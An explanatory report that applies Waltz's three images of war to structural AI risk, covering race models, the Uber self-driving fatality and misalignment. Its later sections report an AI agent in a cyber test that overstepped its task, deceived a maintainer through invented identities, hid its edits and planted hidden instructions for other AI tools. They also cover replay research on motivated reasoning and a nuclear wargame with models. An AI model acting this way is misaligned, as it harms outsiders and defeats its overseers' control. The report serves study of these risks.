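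A team that knows its own capability reasons differently. If it is weak, it will probably lose unless it reduces safety, so it has little reason to avoid the risk. Each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages about 1.33, which gives an average safety level of 0.67 and a one in three chance of disaster.

When both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows exactly how far it must cut its precautions to overtake the leader. With enmity at 1, it would cut them to zero, because losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A team ahead by 0.3 therefore works at a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. The average risk over all possible leads is 42 percent.

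So the teams are safest when they know least. In Fearon's argument, an inspector who could measure both armies accurately might prevent a war, whereas publishing both teams' capabilities could make this race more dangerous. The last column shows exceptions. When enmity is lower and cutting corners helps more, teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own are safer than teams that know only their own.

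In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now know much more about how hard AI is and which approaches work. Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. With five teams instead of two, and the other numbers as in the middle column, the risk is 60 percent even under complete ignorance.

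The paper does not apply the one-agent test, but its model allows the calculation. In one case, each team knows only its own capability and the risk of disaster is one in three. If one team then takes every precaution, however low its capability, while the other behaves as before, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 percent. The careful team can no longer cause a disaster, but its rival wins more often, including when the rival is weak and has skipped the most precautions. These two effects cancel exactly, so the risk remains one in three.

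But if the rival knows about the change and believes it, the rival will be more careful too, and the risk falls to about 4 percent. Even the team that made the change benefits, because its chance of building a system that works rises from 33 to 44 percent. However, a team that found itself weak would do better to break its word, so the rival has good reason not to believe its promise. An authority that could enforce the promise would make both teams better off, as a court would in Fearon's case of the rising state. In this example, whether one agent can reduce the risk depends on whether anyone can enforce its promise, which is a third-image idea.

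### What later models changed

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states in "a world characterized by anarchy", where luck also affects who wins. One parameter sets how decisive a small lead is. When it is 1, a state that leads by 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of winning. When it is 10, the same lead gives a 99 percent chance. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case, in which the team with the highest score always wins.

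This change reverses the finding about information in many cases. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, which makes the race less worth running, or close, which gives each a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is very decisive. Otherwise, a race in which everyone's capabilities are public is less dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

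The atomic bomb is one of their historical examples. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay until the scientists had done more calculations. The project went ahead quickly partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would not have helped start the work if he had known Germany would fail. Here, more information about the rival would probably have made the race safer.

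*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. A firm is unlikely to slow down if its rival might secretly be speeding up. The 2013 finding is therefore best read as a warning that information can be dangerous in a close race, not as a general argument for secrecy.

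Falling behind a competitor may affect risk as much as being close to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model that Dafoe developed with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, a wide gap between two competitors raises the risk if they are very hostile and lowers it if they are not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a game developed AI less safely when they fell behind. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials would reason in the same way, and might tolerate a chance of more than 10 percent of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

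### Permission and pressure

In the race model, no authority can force the teams to be careful. This lack of authority is a permissive cause, like the small police force in Waltz's example of the banks. But if enmity is zero, both teams take every precaution even though nobody forces them to. Anarchy therefore produces the danger only if the teams also want to beat each other and cutting corners helps them do it.

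Either permission or pressure can disappear while the other remains. A rule that forced both teams to take every precaution would remove the risk even if they hated each other, and so would friendship without a rule. Waltz's third image is mainly about permission, while writers on structural AI risk are often more concerned with pressure. Waltz's account of preventive war includes pressure too, but that pressure also depends on how fast a rival is growing, which anarchy does not determine.

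Gan tries to measure how much each of two pressures contributes to the speed of AI development. One is a contest in which developers that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. The other is a shared hazard. A developer that speeds up adds to a danger that threatens all of them, but it counts only its own share of the loss. Gan models what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they may use to make AI more capable.

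The model starts from a scenario in which racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule would reduce this to about 4 percent. Removing the contest first, while leaving the shared hazard, eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference. The share attributed to the contest depends on the order of removal, because each pressure strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference. If racing carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, its average share falls to 44 percent.

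Gan calls these figures illustrations, and the contest's large role is partly an assumption. Because nobody has observed how strongly developers respond to the chance of winning, Gan set that response at the strength that would make them put half of their computing power into research, the level he had assumed for a race. The shared hazard and ordinary impatience could explain only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to explain the rest.

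A more robust result is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals only partly slow down. One developer's restraint still does some good in Gan's model, so the one-agent test is a matter of degree. He adds that rivals may respond differently to a different kind of prize, and need not slow down at all.

Not everyone agrees that the pressure is as strong as it is in these models. Some advocates of racing believe it is their country's best choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They argue that winning would bring less benefit than advocates expect, that racing increases several risks, and that it makes opponents more likely to race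 too. If they are right, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. Some of the pressure would then come from what governments believe about AI and about each other, and better information or leadership could reduce it even under anarchy.

### Who can stop a developer

Developers in the same country do not live under anarchy. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

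The letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the letter, even though it thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

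The government's legal basis was uncertain. The letter relied on export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. But a customer who types a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating this as a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

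The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government first let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), then lifted the controls on June 30. By the next day, Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

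The order also seems to have affected a competitor. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners on June 26. It received approval for a wider release in July. An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary system and said that it created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies could hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The penalty in the stag hunt can likewise influence hunters who never incur it.

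If the United Nations told the United States or China to withdraw an AI system, either government could refuse, and nobody could shut the system down without risking a war. If a government ordered Anthropic to withdraw one, the company could object publicly, and people who thought the order was illegal could ask a court to cancel it, but Anthropic could not simply ignore it. The third image therefore fits rivalry between the United States and China better than rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

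But an authority that can stop a developer does not necessarily end a race. The June order concerned the security of two models at one company, not how fast all the developers were working. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House providing for safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. So the permissive cause between American developers is the lack of a rule. Waltz's teamsters were in a similar position when they attacked the first oil pipelines, because a government could settle the matter but had not yet done so.

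A government may hesitate to make such a rule partly because it has rivals of its own. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that the new American limits threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. An official who believes this will be reluctant to restrain American developers, even if they would all accept a common rule. Anarchy between states can therefore sustain a race between companies under the same government.

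Developers in different countries face anarchy more directly. The US government can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, and the Chinese government can order DeepSeek to do the same, but no authority can bind both companies to the same rule unless the two governments agree on it.

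## One fatal crash explained three ways

Competition between companies in one country is easier to study than rivalry between governments, because someone with legal powers can investigate when things go wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's civilian example of structural risk involves this kind of competition. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings twenty months later.

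### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own sensors and driving software. Investigators worked out the sequence of events from the car's records and cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
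| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changes back to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay in braking begins |
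| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, which would have taken about 2.1 seconds. But the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually one that was standing still. Uber also had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered people who did.

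The one-second delay was deliberate. When avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than Uber allowed, the software waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

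All this left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had weakened the other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. About five months before the crash, Uber began sending out one operator per car instead of two, which doubled the miles it could log with the same number of operators, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in less than a year. The self-driving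 unit had no safety manager, though it employed more than 1,000 people.

### Two explanations for the missing brakes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account nine months before the NTSB published its own. They wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make Uber's car look worse than its competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

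Press reports support much of this. Business Insider reported, citing employees and internal documents, that a ride planned for Khosrowshahi around April was part of the reason for turning off emergency braking. Uber was also far behind its competitor Waymo. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to travel 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles in California, according to a New York Times report that 12News relayed. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit, but a briefing on its progress that spring changed his mind, according to ABC15's *Tempe police release dash cam video of deadly Uber crash*. So the staff were probably right to think a good impression mattered.

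The NTSB gives only technical reasons. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently.

The two accounts overlap on false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason is both embarrassing and dangerous. In the eighteen months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times. The NTSB does not blame these collisions on false alarms, but they show why engineers might have had reasons unrelated to competitors to worry about sudden braking.

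The technical explanation is still incomplete. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. When it resumed testing nine months later, both systems were active. The obstacles were real, but Uber could have overcome them before testing on public roads. Market and career pressure may explain why it did not, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed employees. The NTSB traces Uber's failures to an "inadequate safety culture" but does not examine whether market or career pressure shaped it.

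Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also too quick to rule out the software as a cause. They wrote that it detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. It did detect her, but it predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then stopping in time required harder braking than Uber's system allowed.

### Changing one thing at a time

One can apply the one-agent test to the crash by changing each cause separately. The assignment of causes to images below is this report's interpretation, since neither the NTSB nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Waltz's scheme.

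| Finding | Image | Type of cause | If only this had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was watching a show | First | Permissive | Probably no crash |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk | First | Efficient | No crash at that place and time |
| The software could not predict her path | Second | Efficient | No crash, according to Uber's simulation of later software |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking | Second | Permissive | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
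| Uber delayed and limited its own braking | Second | Permissive | Impact at about 23 mph |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings | Second | Permissive | A crash was less likely, by an unknown amount |
| Staff wanted to impress their chief executive and keep up with competitors | Second and third | Efficient cause of Uber's choices | Unknown |
| Arizona required no safety plan | Third, loosely | Permissive | Depends on the rule |

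The figure of 23 mph is a rough calculation from the NTSB's data. It assumes that the software recognized the danger when it actually did, but braked at once with the settings Uber adopted after the crash. Volvo ran the 20 simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when the British group Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track, with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

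The operator's inattention was a permissive cause, even though the NTSB names it as the probable cause. The car was already on course to hit Herzberg, and the operator was there to stop it. Her inattention let the collision happen, much as a weak police force lets robberies happen. Most of Uber's failures were also permissive.

The crash had permissive causes in all three images, whereas in Waltz's pattern only the third image supplies one. Uber and the state government could each have stopped the car in several ways, and each missing safeguard was a permissive cause. Waltz was concerned with one missing safeguard between states, an authority above them.

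Such an authority existed in Arizona. Eight days after the crash, the governor had the state suspend Uber's tests, which it could have done earlier. The permissive cause was therefore the lack of a rule, as it was for American AI developers in 2026. In Arizona, developers testing self-driving cars with an operator inside needed no permit and did not have to submit a safety plan. The federal government asked for safety reports but did not require them, and by the time of the NTSB's report only 16 developers had submitted one, although California alone had given testing permits to 62.

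Rivalry between American states brings the case a little closer to the third image. Fortune (2018) reported that regulators in San Francisco had quickly stopped Uber's tests there after an incident involving one of its cars at a red light. Uber made the Phoenix area its main testing ground, and a company document gave a "favorable regulatory environment" as one reason, according to Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. If Arizona alone had been strict, Herzberg might have lived, but Uber could have tested the same cars in another permissive state unless a federal rule prevented it.

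Any such rule would have helped only if it required the right things. A permit does not stop an operator from watching television, and the NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether the stricter states' rules work. Pennsylvania's later guidance would have been more relevant, because it calls for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph, and Uber's car was traveling at about 44 mph.

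### Kinds of risk or ways of looking at one risk

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone also use the Uber crash. They classify it as a risk with structural causes because engineers had an incentive to trade safety for performance. They add that it could equally count as an accident because some incompetence was also involved. Because of such overlaps, they treat structure as a perspective and reject questions about how much of AI risk is structural.

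Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software misjudges one pedestrian in 100, that the operator is looking away a third of the time, and that the car hits someone only when both happen. If the two failures are independent, the car hits one pedestrian in 300. Perfect software would remove the whole risk, and so would a perfectly attentive operator. Each cause accounts for 100 percent of the risk, and the shares add up to 200 percent.

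Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. That question has an answer, though it can be hard to find. In the example, software that misjudged only one pedestrian in 1,000 would cut the risk by 90% if the operator stayed equally attentive. But people watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which the NTSB calls "automation complacency". If the better software led the operator to look away two-thirds of the time, the risk would fall by only 80%.

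Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer but makes the kind of claim they reject. Krueger thinks that "the large majority" of the risk that AI will destroy humanity (existential risk, or x-risk) is structural, like climate change. If structure is only a perspective, the claim cannot be true or false. It makes sense if it means that changing any one developer's behavior would do little to reduce most of the risk. Clarke and Whittlestone allow this reading, since they accept that it is sometimes useful to speak of risks that arise mostly from structural factors.

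### Whether to call it an accident

Krueger objects mainly to dividing risks into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, and that it excuses people who knew the danger and went ahead. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the harm. He thinks the most likely culprits are ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post had made a similar objection about Uber, finding it hard to believe that the engineers didn't realize they were making the car less safe.

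Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, likewise wrote in a separate statement that Herzberg's death "was not an accident", because everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger that the word "accident" often has the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

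Steven Byrnes, another participant, gave an example that favors Shah. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted a word for outcomes unwanted by the people who switched on an AI system, however careless they had been. Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger was describing negligent harms, which lie between accident and misuse.

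A scale from criminal law, which came up in both discussions, fills that gap. Intent means wanting the harm. Oblique intent means knowing the harm will follow as a side effect, recklessness means knowing it might, and negligence means not knowing it might when one should have. Only the last step, accident, covers harm nobody could have been expected to foresee.

Nobody intended Herzberg's death, so it was not misuse, but it was not an accident in this narrow sense either. The operator knew that Uber banned phones. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona law defines as a reckless offense. In 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company.

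The case that Uber was reckless is still fairly strong. The company knew that its software would make mistakes, which was why it employed operators, and that some operators used their phones. Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, had also emailed top management about frequent accidents, as Sherman reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018). He sent the warning only days before the crash, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018). But the unit had real technical reasons for switching off Volvo's brakes, and the law counts taking a known risk as reckless only if it was unjustified.

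The legal scale measures what a person wanted and knew, which determines whether a harm was misuse. Waltz's images locate the cause, which determines whether the harm was structural. One event can therefore be both reckless and structural, so the three AI categories cannot divide all risks into separate groups. Misuse comes closest to being a distinct kind of risk, because somebody either wanted the harm or did not. "Accident" covers nearly everything else, from bad luck to recklessness. Structure is a way of looking at either, and becomes a kind of risk only where changing any one agent would make little difference.

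### Ranking the causes

Causes can be ranked even when it is unclear how much each one contributed. Waltz thought that every war has causes in more than one image, but he ranked the third image first because it explains why wars keep happening no matter who starts them.

Commentators on the crash also ranked its causes, but disagreed about the order. The NTSB's formal finding puts the operator first and lists Uber's safety culture among the contributing factors. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), however, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the safety culture as the deeper problem and the failings of the operator and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem". 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* puts the poor procedures for operators and the operator first. It puts the software second because every prototype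 makes mistakes.

Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. The operator was a major cause of Herzberg's death, because she would probably have prevented it if she had been paying attention. She matters much less to the risk that Uber's cars would eventually kill somebody, since Uber had already caught 18 other operators with their phones, and people are generally bad at monitoring machines that seldom fail. The company's organization matters most to that risk. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention while they drove and kept the cars below 25 mph. Each of these changes would make several different crashes less likely.

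The missing rule matters more for the combined risk from all developers. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, any other company could still test in Arizona the way Uber had. This is closest to Waltz's reason for ranking the third image first, although existing governments could have made the missing rule.

The comparison with Waymo counts against treating competition as the main explanation for Uber's record. Waymo was in the same market and also drove in Arizona, under the same loose rules, yet it reported far fewer interventions. A condition that both companies shared cannot explain that difference, just as anarchy cannot explain why democracies fight each other less than other states do. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Waymo's figure comes from California and Uber's from Arizona. Competition may also have affected Uber more, since Uber was well behind and the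 pressure to cut corners may be strongest on the company that is losing.

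## What the three images leave out: AI systems as actors and harm without conflict

The software in Uber's car wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going, but it had no aim that conflicted with Uber's. Weapons have a similar place in Waltz's account of war, in which leaders may fear them but still make every decision.

An incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows how well this usually works. In October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. Firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain into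 waiting for orders. An explanation of why the torpedo was not fired might mention Arkhipov's character, the Soviet rules for launching or the rivalry between the superpowers, but it would not need to consider the torpedo's goals, because a torpedo has none.

### A fourth kind of cause

That question can make sense for advanced AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore list four sources of catastrophic risk, whose causes they label intentional, structural, accidental and internal. The internal cause covers "rogue AIs", which might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, acquire new goals as their surroundings change, deceive their supervisors or seek power.

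Shah and colleagues call their version misalignment and require that the system "knowingly" cause harm against its developer's intent. A system is misaligned if it gives an answer it knows to be false in a form its human reviewers cannot fault, but it has made a mistake if it burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They use "know" very broadly, to include an instinctive bias learned in training and even a sincere belief, also learned in training, that some harmful action is good. They treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI system as the adversary in misalignment.

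The last column of this table adds Waltz's images for comparison.

| Source of risk in Hendrycks and colleagues | Their label for the cause | Nearest area in Shah and colleagues | Nearest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Misuse | First |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Mistakes, in part | Second |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Structural risk | Third |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Misalignment | None, or a new first image |

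### A first image for machines

Explaining harm by misalignment resembles the first image because it places the cause in the actor's dispositions. Saying that a system lied because it had learned to value approval over truth is much like saying that a king went to war out of pride.

But human nature, as Augustine and Spinoza understood it, is universal and fixed, whereas an AI system's dispositions come from training. They differ between models, even models from the same company, and the company can change them. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after one update and less so when OpenAI restored the previous version. So Waltz's objection that a constant cannot explain a change does not apply to AI systems.

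The better parallel is with Borberg, who blamed wars on particular leaders and wanted experts to screen them. A developer can examine a model before giving it any power and can decline to release it. Borberg could not hope for that much control over who heads a government.

A leader's character also has causes, as the upbringing of the Southern presidents suggests, but companies don't make leaders the way they make AI models. When a model has a bad disposition, one can ask what was wrong with its developer's tests, which moves the explanation to the second image. If competition left no time for better tests, the explanation moves to the third. In discussing the AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that natural selection among AI systems could favor selfish traits. Those traits, though internal to the systems, would then be an effect of rivalry.

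The fourth category is still needed. Developers shape a model's dispositions indirectly, by rewarding some behavior in training and hoping that the model generalizes from it as they intended. If a careful developer with no competitors could still end up with a dangerous model, then part of the cause is internal to the model, and none of Waltz's images covers that kind of cause. How large that part is remains unclear.

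Coker asked in 2018 whether AI should count as a "fourth image". He criticized Waltz for believing, to the end of his life, that people's fate depends mostly on their relations with other people and not with technology. Coker borrowed a broad idea of agency from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom anything that permits, facilitates or prevents an action has agency, whether or not it intends anything. A hammer has agency in this sense, and so did the 2.7 million horses that the German army used in the Second World War. Coker classed machines with the horses, as things that extend what people can do without being intentional agents themselves.

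Agency in this sense is close to what Waltz called a permissive cause, although Coker does not make the connection. It suits the railroads of 1914 very well, but it is less suited to an AI system that works out a plan, meets resistance and changes the plan. Coker thought such machines were a long way off, and he left the question of a fourth image largely open. He speculated that very intelligent machines might lose interest in fighting and go on strike, which would make a fourth image unnecessary.

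### What Claude Mythos 5 did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It let the agents use the open internet to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to see the most the models could do.

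AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. A maintainer refused the code. The model's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, set off AISI's alarms on July 28, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

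AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 actions against real people and organizations that went beyond the task, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 took those 17 actions, and the other figures are derived from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
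|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The models had broadly the same task and access, so the difference between them suggests that something about Mythos 5 mattered. But Mythos 5 was the same model in all 43 runs and stayed within bounds in 34 of them, so its dispositions alone cannot explain why it misbehaved in some runs and not others.

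The difference between runs may be partly due to chance. It may also be partly due to the instructions, because AISI set up some runs wrongly, leading the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The nine runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

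AISI also blamed itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In Waltz's terms, the model's behavior was the efficient cause and these gaps were permissive causes. The gaps were organizational, so the incident belongs partly to the second image.

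### Replaying the attack

Waltz doubted that evidence could ever settle what human nature is like. Researchers studying a model have an advantage over him, because they can return to the same moment, change one fact and see what the model does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did this with the attack on the open-source project.

The researchers started from a summary of Mythos 5's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks rely on such summaries to keep track of what they have done. They edited the summary to say or imply that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

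With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every trial, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Its restraint may be partly misleading, because it showed more awareness than the others that it might be being tested, and models that suspect a test generally hold back.

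The models look more alike in these replays than in the original runs, perhaps because each one took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already prepared. Similarly, a general who inherits a mobilization may go through with a war he would not have planned. That cannot be the only reason, because other models also attacked outsiders in some of the researchers' 100 separate scenarios.

It is hard to decide whether Mythos 5 acted "knowingly", as Shah and colleagues require. It often described the maintainer as simulated, and if it had simply been wrong about this, the attack would be closer to a mistake. But its reasons were bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all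 favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and call this "motivated reasoning". Ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern is evidence against an innocent mistake. Spinoza found the same fault in people, whose reason gives way to what they already want.

The models' actions differed from what they said, which also weakens the comparison with Borberg's screening. An examiner who only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have passed the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this.

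### Language models as heads of state

An AI system could also make a government's decisions about war, which would bring it directly into Waltz's subject. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models would behave in that position. Three models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, over 329 turns in all. GPT-5.2's restraint made it lose every game that had no deadline.

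In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell when it did.

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
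|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme options. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

As in AISI's test, both the model and the situation affected the results. On the study's escalation scale, the first use of nuclear weapons scores 450 and full nuclear war 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was about 850 in both cases. Someone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have underestimated how far it could escalate.

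These figures are weak evidence about a model's character. There were few games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in the scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behavior. The instructions also gave the leaders temperaments and described one as unpredictable, so some of the boldness came from the role, not the model.

None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. This is the closest thing in the study to a shared nature. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The second explanation is partly about the models' situation, since a reputation for weakness is dangerous only when others might exploit it.

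AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats a widely reported claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. In the study, both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of games. The figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons.

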